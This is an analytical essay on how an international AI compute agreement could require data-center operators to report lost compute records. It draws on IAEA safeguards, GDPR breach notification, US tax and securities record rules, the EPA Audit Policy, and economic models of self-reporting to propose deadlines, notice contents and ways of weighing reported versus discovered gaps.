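Reporting a loss after an attack raises two problems that an AI agreement might share. First, an operator may be unable to reach its equipment to find out what is missing. Paragraph 68 of INFCIRC/153 allows for this, because a state can report a possible loss and give only an estimate. Second, a detailed report could help an attacker choose the next target. The parties could let an operator report a loss at once and show the sensitive details to inspectors on its own premises. INFCIRC/153 already allows inspectors to view sensitive design information this way.

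### Why a lost log resembles a broken seal

Special reports are about lost material, while an AI agreement would need reports about lost records. If a scheduler log is missing, the verifier can no longer tell whether the chips did forbidden work. Similarly, when inspectors find a broken seal, the container may still hold everything it held before, but they can no longer rely on the seal to show it.

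After a seal breaks, inspectors can open the container and measure the contents again, but a finished computation leaves no material to measure. The closest equivalent is to regenerate the lost traffic and check that it matches its commitment. If that is impossible, the verifier has to rely on other evidence, such as power readings.

That evidence may not last long. If the operator deletes records after 90 days, it will soon legitimately delete the surviving records from the same period too. Early notice gives the verifier time to place a hold on deletion.

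INFCIRC/153 offers no direct precedent for reporting lost records. It requires plants to keep records for five years, but losing them is not one of the two cases in which paragraph 68 requires a special report. This omission matters less than it would for AI because inspectors can often make up for a lost ledger by measuring the material again. The missing camera data at Karaj, in Iran, are a closer parallel because the IAEA lost information there rather than material.

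Both cases in paragraph 68 would still be useful. The limit on lost material would become a limit in chip-hours. The rule on containment would cover failures of the monitoring equipment, which the verifier needs to know about even if they are brief.

### An illustrative clause for compute records

The following illustrative clause has two tiers, a routine report and a prompt notice. It uses the earlier example of a country with 50 sites and a yearly error budget of 10²⁴ operations, or about 690,000 chip-hours.

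1. **Routine report.** By the seventh day of each month, the operator lists every loss it discovered in the previous month, with the dates, the chip-hours affected and a short note on the cause. It numbers its reports consecutively and sends one even if it has no losses to list.
2. **Prompt notice of a large loss.** If a loss covers, or may cover, more than 7,000 chip-hours, the operator notifies the verifier within 72 hours of discovering it. It does the same if smaller losses at one site add up to more than 7,000 chip-hours in a calendar month.
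3. **Prompt notice of a monitoring failure.** If a tap stops working, or someone opens or bypasses it, the operator notifies the verifier as soon as it knows, however few chip-hours this affects.
4. **Regular checks.** Every week, the operator confirms that all required records are present and recomputes the hashes for a quarter of its store, so that it covers the whole store every four weeks.
5. **Record of the investigation.** For every loss, whatever its size, the operator records what it did to find the cause and extent, and keeps this record for five years.

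The reporting limit of 7,000 chip-hours is about 1 percent of the national budget. The clause would treat some of the earlier examples as follows:

| Event | Chip-hours affected | What the operator sends |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours of traffic from 500 chips disappear | 1,000 | Routine report |
| The tap on 500 chips fails for six hours | Up to 3,000 | Prompt notice, because a tap stopped |
| The only scheduler log for 10,000 chips over 30 days disappears | 7.2 million | Prompt notice, because of the size |
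| A script deletes records after 60 days instead of 90 at a site with 100,000 chips | 72 million | Prompt notice, because of the size |

The tap failure is below the reporting limit, but reporting it while it is still going on lets the verifier watch the site's power readings more closely or ask for another tap.

The weekly checks prevent an operator from meeting the reporting deadline by never looking for losses. If a script deletes files, the operator should notice within seven days and notify the verifier by day 10. Records made on the day of the accident would then have about 80 days left before their scheduled deletion. Damage that only a hash check can detect might take four weeks to find, so the notice could come on day 31. Skipping the checks would itself breach the agreement.

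An operator must give notice even if it expects to recover the records, and it can withdraw the notice if it succeeds. This requirement and the rule that adds up small losses will both produce some unnecessary notices. If a typical loss covers 3,000 chip-hours, three in one month would exceed the limit. Across 50 honest sites with four losses each per year, that would happen about three times a year. This is manageable because a notice starts an exchange of information and is not an accusation.

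Small losses must still count against the error budget. Otherwise each of the 50 sites could lose just under 7,000 chip-hours a month without a prompt notice, adding up to almost 4.2 million a year, six times the national budget. If the operators listed these losses truthfully, the first month's routine reports would show almost 350,000 lost chip-hours, about twice the 30-day cap of 174,000 suggested earlier. If they left the losses out, the verifier would have to find the gaps through its random challenges.

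## What a notice must say and when: breach-notification and record-keeping rules

The illustrative clause gives an operator 72 hours from discovery to report a large loss, but does not define discovery or list what the notice must contain. European data protection law has the same deadline and more detailed rules on both points. Some US rules on tax, brokerage and government records are closer in subject because they deal with the loss of the records themselves.

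### Data breaches under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organizations handle personal data. Its definition of a data breach includes accidental loss and destruction as well as leaks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national data protection authorities coordinate, summarizes the duties in *Personal data breaches what to do* (2025). In a confidentiality breach, data reach someone who should not have them. In an integrity breach, someone changes data without authorization or by accident. In an availability breach, an organization loses data or access to them, as happens when an operator loses a compute record.

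An organization must notify its national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice should cover:

- the nature of the breach
- a contact point for further information
- the possible consequences
- what the organization has done, or proposes to do, about the breach

If the organization knows little by the deadline, it sends an initial notice and adds to it as the investigation continues. If it misses the deadline, it must explain the delay. A company that processes data for another organization must alert that organization promptly. An AI agreement would need the same rule for operators that rent storage from someone else.

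An organization counts as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The notification period does not necessarily start with the first alert, although the EDPB expects organizations to act on any initial alert and establish whether a breach has occurred. Organizations therefore have time to rule out a false alarm, but they can also delay becoming aware by investigating slowly.

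A data center could fix the start of the 72 hours more precisely. The weekly check in the illustrative clause produces a list of missing and damaged files at a known time. If the operator sent the verifier a hash of each list as soon as the check finished, it could not later change the recorded date of discovery. The 72 hours would run from the first check that found a loss. A dishonest operator could still falsify the list before hashing it, and the hashes would not establish when an employee noticed a loss between checks.

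Organizations must record the facts, effects and remedy of every breach in a register, including breaches they need not report. The authority can inspect the register. A breach is not necessarily an infringement of the GDPR, so the authority does not have to act against an organization that reports one.

### When a backup makes a notice unnecessary

Breavington and Zang (2022), in *EDPB guidelines on personal data breach notifications*, explain when a firm must notify the authority after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a firm's data and demand money to unlock them. If the criminals took no copy and the firm quickly restores everything from an electronic backup, an entry in the register may be enough. Breavington and Zang read the EDPB's guidelines as suggesting a rough limit of 72 hours for the restoration. A firm with only paper files to restore from will probably have to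 notify the authority, because the work takes longer and some information, such as metadata, may be impossible to recover.

An organisation may have to report a breach even if it recovers the data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital can restore its data within a few days of an attack, but it must still notify the authority and the patients because it has had to cancel or postpone surgery.

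An operator that restores its missing files within 72 hours, and shows that they match their hashes, would need only an entry in its routine monthly report. If restoration takes longer, the operator should send a prompt notice even if it eventually recovers everything, because the verifier may want to challenge those records in the meantime.

Rebuilding a scheduler log from billing records would be more like restoring data from paper. The chip-hour total might be right, but the batch sizes and software settings needed for a rerun would probably be missing. The operator should report such a record as lost and offer the reconstruction as supporting evidence.

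### The proposed move to 96 hours

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, organizations would report only higher-risk breaches, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, using a common template.

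The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It kept both the 96-hour deadline and the requirement that a breach be likely to cause a high risk, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only once the Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done as of November 24, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). EU leaders aim to finish all the simplification packages by the end of 2027. Until the change becomes law, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply.

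A May 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the higher threshold would not change the duty to document every breach. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) shows why that duty matters, arguing that authorities and courts may have to reconstruct facts that organizations no longer need to record. The warning concerns documentation duties in general, but it would apply strongly to an operator that had kept no account of how it lost a log.

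For compute records, the extra day would do little harm. If a script deleted files just after one weekly check, the operator would notify the verifier by day 11 instead of day 10, with most of the 90-day retention period left. The higher threshold is a worse model because each organization assesses the risk of its own breach. An operator that wanted to hide a training run would always conclude that its loss was harmless. A fixed limit in chip-hours would make this harder, though the operator could still understate how much a record covered.

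### How many notices are late or missing

Little public evidence shows how well organizations meet the GDPR deadline. CookieLawInfo, a website on privacy compliance, reports that Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for failing to notify a breach promptly and document it properly. It also cites an analysis by the law firm Linklaters, which found that breach notifications rose by an average of 66 percent compared with the GDPR's first year. Neither figure shows what share of notices were late. Notifications may have risen because breaches became more common or because organizations became more willing to report them. Authorities also cannot directly count breaches that nobody reports.

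Under an AI agreement, random challenges could provide a better estimate because they would also detect losses that operators had not reported. Suppose that over a year the verifier's challenges land on 40 missing records across the country, 38 of which operators had already reported. The estimated share of missing records that went unreported would be 5 percent. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 17 percent, and the uncertainty would be greater if several of the records were lost in the same accident.

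### What US taxpayers do when they lose electronic records

The closest existing rule on lost records is the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) *Revenue Procedure 98-25* (1998). It applies to taxpayers that keep their accounts on computers and have at least $10 million in assets, and to some with less. A taxpayer must promptly notify the IRS if electronic records are lost, stolen, destroyed or damaged, or can no longer be processed. It must also do so if it finds that records are incomplete or materially inaccurate. These duties still apply if the taxpayer hires another company to store the records.

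The notice must identify the affected records and include a plan for replacing or restoring them, with a timetable. The IRS tells the taxpayer if it objects to the plan, and may accept less than full restoration when circumstances justify it. The taxpayer must give notice "promptly," but the procedure does not define this as a number of days.

Two examples show how the rule applies when a company changes its computer systems. Taxpayer A installs new accounting software that cannot read its old records, but its hardware can still retrieve and process them, so A does not have to notify the IRS. Taxpayer B replaces its hardware, and the new system cannot process the old records. B must notify the IRS and propose a solution, such as converting all the records at once, converting them by a set date, or paying another company to process them on a compatible system.

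The IRS thus expects a notice even though B's files may be intact. The same rule for an AI data center would require a notice when the operator retires the last chips that could exactly repeat an old computation. The operator knows about this in advance, so an AI agreement could require it to submit its plan before switching off the old equipment.

#### Sampling checks and relief from penalties

The procedure recommends checking stored records every year by a method the US National Archives developed for magnetic tapes. In a library with up to 1,800 tapes or other storage units, staff should read a random sample of 20 percent or 50 units, whichever is more. In a larger library, they should read 384 units.

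A taxpayer that loses only part of the data on a storage unit avoids the procedure's penalties if it has kept evidence of its checks showing that it followed this sampling standard. It must still substantiate the figures on its tax return. Without this relief, penalties range from a formal notice of inadequate records to criminal prosecution for willful failure.

The number 384 probably comes from the standard formula for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95 percent confidence:

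*1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384.*

Such a sample would almost certainly reveal widespread damage. But if only 0.1 percent of the units in a large library are damaged, the sample has about a 32 percent chance of including at least one damaged unit, according to the formula for random challenges. Passing the test therefore shows that a taxpayer checked its records, but it is much weaker evidence that all of them are readable.

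An AI agreement could offer similar relief to operators that carry out the checks in the illustrative clause. The relief should apply only to penalties for poor record-keeping. The missing chip-hours would still count against the error budget, just as a taxpayer must still support its return after losing part of a tape. Operators should still have to report the loss. *Revenue Procedure 98-25* is unclear about whether taxpayers must report a partial loss, because it makes the duty to notify subject to the passage on partial losses, which mentions only penalties.

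#### Agreed limits on what to keep

A taxpayer may also ask the IRS for a record retention limitation agreement, which works much like an agreed rotation schedule. The taxpayer describes the records it wants to discard and explains why they will never matter for tax purposes. The agreement normally does not cover accounting systems added later, so the taxpayer has to keep a new system's records until the IRS has evaluated that system. Under an AI agreement, a new cluster or logging system would similarly stay outside the existing deletion schedule until both parties had approved it.

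The IRS may test whether a taxpayer's stored records are authentic, readable and complete without treating the test as an examination of the tax owed. A verifier could likewise test an operator's storage before suspecting the operator of anything.

### Brokers, government agencies and AI developers

Rule 17a-11 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires a broker that fails to keep its required books and records current to give notice the same day, specifying which records are missing or out of date. The broker then has 48 hours to report what it has done, or is doing, to correct the situation. The first deadline can be very short because the first notice contains only what the broker already knows.

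Under 36 CFR part 1230, US government agencies must promptly report the accidental destruction of federal records to the National Archives. They describe the records and the circumstances, state what safeguards will prevent further losses, and, where appropriate, explain how they tried to salvage or reconstruct what was lost. Agencies report unlawful destruction in the same way, so they do not have to decide whether a loss was accidental or unlawful before reporting it.

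AI laws do not yet have an obvious equivalent. The EU's AI Act includes duties to keep the logs that high-risk AI systems generate, but its incident reports cover serious harm, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and not missing logs. The high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi*, a French-language interview with a digital rights organization. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but that duty does not appear to cover the loss of a log by itself.

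The GDPR could apply to a lost compute record that contained personal data, such as users' prompts. But the notice would go to a data protection authority, and the operator would have to send it only if the loss might harm the people concerned. A missing scheduler log that covered millions of chip-hours might contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR would not require a notice.

The main rules differ as follows:

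| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Follow-up | Relief from penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Breach that may put people at risk, including accidental loss | 72 hours after awareness | Nature, consequences, remedy, contact | Further details as the investigation continues | None automatic, but the authority may take no action |
| *Revenue Procedure 98-25* | Electronic tax records missing, damaged or impossible to process | Promptly | Records affected and a restoration plan | IRS may object to the plan or accept partial restoration | For some partial losses, if the taxpayer did sampling checks |
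| Rule 17a-11 | Broker's books missing or out of date | Same day | Records affected | Report on corrective action within 48 hours | None in the notice rule |
| 36 CFR part 1230 | Unlawful or accidental destruction of federal records | Promptly | Records, circumstances, safeguards, salvage efforts | No fixed timetable for a second report | None in the reporting rule |

### A completed notice for an invented loss

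A notice for compute records needs the GDPR's staged reporting, the restoration plan from the tax procedure, and the safeguards that the National Archives asks for. It also needs three items that none of the four rules requires: the commitments for the missing records, the largest number of chip-hours those records could have covered, and any deletion hold on related evidence.

In the following invented case, a site moves its traffic records to new storage equipment. The next weekly check cannot find two days of records from a group of 1,000 chips. All times are in UTC.

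| Item | Operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Notice | Site 12, notice 3 of 2028, initial version, sent March 10 at 16:40 |
| Discovery | The weekly check could not find the files on March 9 at 02:10 |
| Last confirmed present | Weekly check on March 2 |
| Missing records | Traffic from 1,000 chips on February 20 and 21 |
| Commitments | All hashes received from tap 7 on those two days; the tap worked throughout |
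| Largest possible loss | 48,000 chip-hours, or about 7 percent of the national yearly budget |
| Surviving evidence | Scheduler logs, power readings, model weights and job settings |
| Deletion hold | In place since March 9 for all surviving evidence, which rotation would otherwise delete from May 20, and for the old disks |
| Cause | Unknown. The site moved its storage on March 6, and staff are checking whether the transfer skipped files |
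| Risk to other records | Sites 3 and 9 had planned to use the same transfer script and have postponed their moves |
| Open challenges or announced inspections | None when the check failed or when the operator sent this notice |
| Recovery plan | Search the old disks by March 17; regenerate the remaining traffic by March 31 and compare the hashes |
| Next update | March 17 |
| Contact | Site records manager, through the national authority |

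The operator sent this notice 38.5 hours after the failed check, so it met the 72-hour deadline. The two weekly checks show that the files disappeared between March 2 and March 9. The entry on open challenges and announced inspections shows whether the operator already had reason to expect someone to find the gap.

The notice does not name any models or customers, since the operator can show such details to inspectors on its own premises.

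Suppose the operator finds nothing on the old disks but has regenerated part of the traffic by March 31. The new copies match the hashes for 36,000 chip-hours, while the inputs for the other 12,000 are gone. The operator would send a final version stating a loss of 12,000 chip-hours, about 1.7 percent of the national budget. It would also report why the transfer failed and how it corrected the script before sites 3 and 9 used it.

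### Would short deadlines produce empty or excessive reports?

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the higher threshold and longer deadline for breach notices. They believe the changes would reduce administrative work without compromising data protection, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*.

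A verifier of AI data centers would receive far fewer notices than a data protection authority does. In the earlier example, 50 sites with four losses each per year would send 200 notices, or about four a week, even if every loss required a prompt notice. The paperwork should be manageable. The IRS estimated in 1998 that its notices and retention agreements would take each affected taxpayer an average of 40 hours a year. At that rate, 50 sites would spend 2,000 hours a year in total, roughly one full-time job. Investigating the losses and restoring the records would take much longer, but operators would have to do most of that work anyway.

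A notice sent within three days, like an early special report to the IAEA, will often leave the cause blank, but it still lets the verifier protect the surviving evidence. If the form required a cause at this stage, staff might guess, and a wrong guess could later look like a lie. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as a cause and separate what staff have observed from what they suspect.

Operators might also send vague notices as a precaution. An operator that reported every month that it "may have lost some records" could later claim to have reported any gap the verifier found. To prevent this, the parties could provisionally count the largest loss the notice could cover against the error budget until the operator narrows it down. A blanket notice for 100,000 chips over 30 days would count as 72 million chip-hours, more than 100 times the national budget. This would also give honest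 operators a reason to describe losses precisely, although one that had just suffered a fire might need weeks to do so. For disasters, the parties could count the provisional figure against the separate allowance suggested earlier, so that it did not use up the routine budget before staff could enter the building.

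## What a reported loss proves, compared with a gap found by inspectors

A prompt notice helps the verifier protect the surviving evidence, whatever caused the loss. But an operator that destroyed a record on purpose can also report the loss as an accident. How much a notice should count in the operator's favor, and how much an unreported gap should count against it, depends on how often honest operators report their losses and how often cheaters do.

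### Updating the chance of cheating

Suppose that 5 percent of losses are deliberate, meaning that the operator destroyed the record to hide forbidden work. Honest operators report 90 percent of their losses. Cheaters report 30 percent of theirs, disguised as accidents. These figures are only an illustration. Out of 1,000 losses, the numbers would be:

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
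| Accidents | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Deliberate losses | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |
| Share that is deliberate | 1.7% | 26.9% | 5% |

A reported loss therefore has about a 1.7 percent chance of involving cheating, down from 5 percent, while a gap found by inspectors has about a 27 percent chance. The two kinds of loss now deserve very different treatment, although almost three in four gaps found by inspectors are still innocent.

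The strength of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the operator cheated, divided by how probable it is if the operator did not. For a report, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. For a discovered gap, it is 0.7 / 0.1, or 7. The verifier multiplies the odds of cheating by this number:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.*

A 5 percent chance means odds of 1 to 19. A discovered gap multiplies those odds by 7, making them 7 to 19, which is again about 27 percent. The verifier can apply the same ratio to sites it trusts more or less. A discovered gap raises the chance that a loss was deliberate from 1 percent to 6.6 percent at a more trusted site, and from 20 percent to 64 percent at a less trusted one.

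The ratio of 7 assumes that the verifier is equally likely to find accidental and deliberate gaps, as it would be with random challenges to gaps of the same size. If the verifier followed a tip-off and was twice as likely to find deliberate gaps, the chance after a discovered gap would be 42 percent.

The result also depends on how cheaters behave:

| Share of losses that cheaters report | Chance of cheating after a report | Chance of cheating after a discovered gap |
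|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 32% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 27% |
| 60% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 99% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

If cheaters learn to report 90 percent of their losses, as honest operators do, both figures return to 5 percent and the verifier learns nothing from either a report or a gap. If they report 99 percent, a discovered gap becomes evidence of honesty. Even if cheaters never reported a loss, a discovered gap would mean only a 34 percent chance of cheating, because honest operators fail to report one loss in ten.

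The parties could estimate the honest reporting rate in the baseline trial by destroying some test records and counting how many the operators report. Nobody can measure the cheaters' rate this way. Cheaters can also do the same calculation and will see that reporting makes them look better. A report is therefore informative only while making a false one carries some disadvantage or risk.

### Why silence usually looks bad

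Economists have studied a similar problem in company disclosures. Suppose a company could be worth anything from $0 to $100 million. Its manager knows the true figure and can prove it at no cost, and investors know this. If nobody disclosed, investors would value every company at the average of $50 million. Managers of companies worth more than that would then disclose. The average of the silent companies would fall to $25 million, so those worth between $25 million and $50 million would disclose too. This continues until only the worst companies have any reason to stay silent, so investors can infer that a silent company is worth very little.

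In practice, managers often do keep quiet. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, seeks an explanation that does not involve business secrets. He considers information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change a company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, a manager sometimes has no information, and investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or withholding something. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with news below some threshold stay silent and hope investors will think they are uninformed.

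Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, a paper written with Woon-Oh Jung, studies how this threshold changes. If company values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 million, and *q* is the probability that a manager has no information, the threshold in millions works out at

*100 × √q / (1 + √q).*

| Chance that a manager has no information | Informed managers stay silent below | Share of silent managers who are hiding something |
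|---|---|---|
| 1% | $9.1 million | 90% |
| 10% | $24.0 million | 68% |
| 25% | $33.3 million | 50% |

When a few managers really know nothing, a surprisingly large number of others can hide bad news by staying silent. If 1 percent know nothing, the 9 percent of informed managers with the worst news can do so. Silence is still evidence of bad news, but it is weaker evidence when ignorance is more common.

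An operator that cannot produce a record is in a similar position to a silent manager. If records never disappeared by accident, the verifier could assume that every missing one was incriminating, since an honest operator would have shown it. Accidental losses weaken that inference. Better backups therefore help both by saving records and by making each remaining gap more suspicious. The percentages in the table do not carry over to AI records, because they assume that good and bad news are equally common, whereas most compute records would presumably show permitted work.

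The comparison also fails because a manager cannot choose to forget a forecast, while an operator can destroy a record and then truthfully say that it has no record to show. Commitments prove that the record once existed, so the operator cannot claim that there was never anything to keep, but they do not show how the record disappeared.

Kwon also describes how investors can discover that a manager withheld information. They learn some bad news on their own, and the manager then releases information showing that things are not as bad as they fear. This reassures them about the company but reveals that the manager had the information all along. The same could happen to an operator that reports some traffic records as lost. If power readings later suggest a large training run, and the operator then produces the records to show that the run was within the limit, it must explain where they were.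 An honest operator may have found them on an old disk. That explanation is much more believable if the operator's first notice, sent before anyone mentioned the power readings, listed the disk and a date for searching it.

### When lower penalties for reporting help

A verifier could encourage reports by treating reported losses more leniently, but too much leniency would weaken the deterrent against breaking the rules. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much to reduce the penalty when people report their own harmful acts to an authority.

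In their basic model, the authority examines people at random and fines those who have committed the act. Anyone who admits the act pays a reduced fine instead, and the authority does not examine them. People who care only about the average cost will admit it if

*reduced fine ≤ probability of examination × full fine.*

Suppose the authority examines 20 percent of people and the full fine is 50, so that a silent offender expects to pay 10. A reduced fine of 25 is too high to persuade anyone to come forward. A reduced fine of 2 persuades everyone, but it lowers the expected fine from 10 to 2, so more people will commit the offense. At a reduced fine of 10, or slightly less, offenders report and the deterrent stays the same. The authority also has fewer people to examine. If 100 out of 1,000 people commit the offense and all of them admit it, the authority needs to examine only 20 percent of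 the other 900, or 180 people instead of 200.

Kaplow and Shavell find that the savings from self-reporting grow when examinations sometimes reach the wrong result. The authority then has to examine more people to achieve the same deterrence, so each admission spares it more work. This is encouraging for an AI agreement, where a verifier may often be unable to tell a technical fault from evasion.

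But an operator who reports an accidental loss is not admitting to cheating. In the model, offenders confess to what they did and accept a penalty for it, whereas a cheating operator would report a disk failure. If the verifier then closed the matter, the operator would get the benefit of reporting without being penalized for the offense. An AI agreement should therefore let timely reporting reduce only the penalty for poor record-keeping, not the penalty for deliberately destroying a record.

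A more detailed version of the model deals with people who admit to something less serious than what they did. People can commit acts of different severity, and the authority may still examine those who have reported. Someone caught lying pays the maximum fine. For example, suppose the maximum is 100, the fine for reporting a minor act is 5, and the fine for reporting the most serious act is 20. The formula in the paper then gives these rates of examination:

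| What the person reports | Fine | Chance of examination | Expected cost for someone who committed the most serious act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20% | 20 |
| A minor act | 5 | 15.8% | 20 |
| The most serious act | 20 | 0% | 20 |

In this model, a serious offender gains nothing by pretending to be a minor one. The authority most often examines people who report nothing, and it can leave alone those who admit the worst act. For AI records, the worst act is hiding a forbidden training run, and no one admits to that in a loss notice. Every notice is therefore like the report of a minor act, so the verifier should check at least a random share of them.

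Handling reports also takes time. If an examination takes ten hours and the authority examines 20 percent of people, each admission saves it two hours on average. But the authority must then process every admission, instead of only the 20 percent of cases it would have found. If processing takes three hours, this adds 2.4 hours on average, which is more than the two hours saved. Kaplow and Shavell therefore suggest that it may not be worth having people report the least harmful acts. Listing small losses in a monthly report, as in the illustrative clause, avoids most of this extra work.

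The model also suggests that early admissions deserve a larger penalty reduction than late ones. When the police have little evidence, a suspect has a good chance of escaping and will confess only for a large discount. Once the police have gathered a lot, a small discount is enough. Feess and Walzl's *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting* considers offenders who learn more about their risk of being caught after committing the act. These offenders value the chance to report later because they can wait and come forward only if the risk turns out to be high. An operator would have the same option if it could still earn credit for a self-report after the verifier announced a challenge.

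### What companies reported to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower fines for self-reported violations since 1995 under its Audit Policy. The EPA divides a fine into two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules, and the other, called the gravity component, punishes the violation. A company that reports can avoid the whole gravity component if it:

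- found the violation through a systematic program of checks
- reported it within 21 days of discovery, before the government or a private plaintiff prompted it
- corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another
- cooperated with the EPA throughout

The reduction is 75 percent if the company found the violation by chance but met the other conditions. Repeated violations and those that may cause serious harm do not qualify.

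By October 1999, about 670 organizations had reported actual or possible violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA presented these numbers as a success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared 137 self-reported Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, with about 3,400 violations, to the cases that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years.

| | Audit Policy | Ordinary enforcement |
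|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping violations | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other violations, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |
| Average fine per violation, before any reduction for reporting | $5,674 | $17,800 in administrative cases, $527,236 in court cases |

In one case, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations at 314 facilities, and 511 of those violations were failures to tell the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Three very large cases, including GTE's, made up almost half of the Audit Policy violations, but even when Pfaff and Sanchirico counted only the first violation in each case, the two main types of reporting violation accounted for more than 70 percent. The comparison of fines is less certain, because about half the fines were missing from the ordinary enforcement data.

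#### Why companies reported mostly minor violations

Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest several explanations, which their data could not test. One is the way the EPA calculates the reduction. Suppose the gravity component makes up a share *x* of the fine, and the company thinks the EPA has a probability *p* of finding the violation by itself. With a full reduction of the gravity component, reporting is cheaper than silence if

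*x > 1 − p.*

In GTE's case, the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98 percent of the fine, so reporting was worthwhile if the chance of detection was more than about 2 percent. This threshold depends only on the gravity component's share of the fine, whatever the fine's size. For a violation that saved the company a lot of money, such as running a plant without pollution controls, the gravity component might be only half the fine, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 percent.

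A cheating AI operator would face a similar choice. An undetected training run might be worth far more to the operator than avoiding any penalty for poor record-keeping, so waiving that penalty would do little to make the operator admit to the run. The waiver would mostly attract reports of ordinary disk failures.

Companies may also have reported minor violations to draw attention away from major ones, which Pfaff and Sanchirico call the "red herring" explanation. A company that reports itself 600 times may look cooperative, or may give inspectors enough cases to keep them busy. Conversations with EPA staff neither confirmed nor ruled out this explanation. Violations of reporting rules may also be easier to find than illegal emissions, and admitting illegal emissions might have exposed a company to private lawsuits.

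An operator could try the same tactic with compute records by promptly reporting every trivial loss and staying silent about one large one. A cheater can report harmless accidents as easily as an honest operator can, so the true likelihood ratio for such reports is close to one. A verifier that mechanically applied the earlier ratio would divide the odds of cheating by three for each report, and five reports would wrongly lower the chance from 5 percent to about 0.02 percent. A report should lower suspicion about the loss it describes, not about the operator's other records.

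If a site's reported losses average 500 chip-hours and the gaps found through random challenges average 50,000, the operator may be choosing which losses to report. Large losses should normally be easier to notice than small ones, so an honest operator's reported losses would be expected to be larger, on average, than the gaps inspectors find.

Pfaff and Sanchirico propose a more direct test. The EPA would announce in selected areas that reporting does not affect a company's chance of being inspected. If companies then reported fewer minor violations, they had probably been using the reports to avoid inspections.

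#### Whether companies that reported did better afterwards

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether facilities covered by the Clean Air Act had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution after they reported violations under the Audit Policy and committed to checking themselves. They also asked whether regulators then inspected these facilities less often.

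On average, facilities that reported their own violations improved their compliance, and regulators scrutinized them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean records. Facilities with worse compliance histories did not show the same improvement, and regulators did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. Regulators seem to have judged fairly well which companies' reports were signs of real improvement.

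The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reports that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, and concludes that the reduced enforcement was warranted. Other evidence is less favorable. Among 178 chemical industry facilities, emissions later followed about the same trend whether or not a facility used the Audit Policy, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of a reduction.

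These results are about companies' later conduct, whereas a verifier wants to know whether a particular loss was accidental. Companies also chose whether to take part, so the better-run ones may have been more willing to report. Still, the findings support using a site's history to set the starting odds that a loss was deliberate. If 2 percent of losses are deliberate at sites with clean histories and 20 percent at sites with poor ones, applying the likelihood ratio of one third means a reported loss has a 0.7 percent chance of being deliberate at a site with a clean history and a 7.7 percent chance at a site with a poor one. A reported loss at a site with a poor history would then be more suspicious than an average loss about which the verifier knew nothing else.

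An AI verifier should be careful about copying the reduction in inspections. *Coerced Confessions* (Toffel 2008), another paper written with Short, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Honest reporting thus seems to depend partly on the inspections it is supposed to replace. If a verifier rewarded a site by cutting its random challenges from 300 a month to 100, the chance of finding a gap of 0.1 percent in any month would fall from 26 to 9.5 percent. Less paperwork or shorter inquiries would be safer rewards for good reporters.

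### What makes a false report risky

Toffel and Short draw on signaling theory, which explains how people can show qualities that others cannot observe directly. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if sending it is too burdensome for the bad ones. They argue that regulators often destroy the signal's value by making voluntary programs as easy and cheap as possible so that more companies will join.

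An AI agreement has to manage the same conflict. Reporting should be easy for honest operators, because a burdensome process would lead them to report fewer losses. If their reporting rate fell from 90 to 60 percent, the chance that a discovered gap indicated cheating would fall from 27 to 8 percent, since many more honest losses would go unreported. The agreement should therefore deter false reports without making reporting burdensome in general. Three features of the reporting duty can help with this.

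#### Notice before any challenge

An operator that sends a notice early gives up the chance that the gap would never be found. After a challenge, that chance is already gone, so honest operators and cheaters will both report nearly everything, and the likelihood ratio moves close to one. If honest operators reported 95 percent of their losses after an inspection announcement and cheaters reported 85 percent, a report would lower the chance of cheating only from 5 to 4.5 percent.

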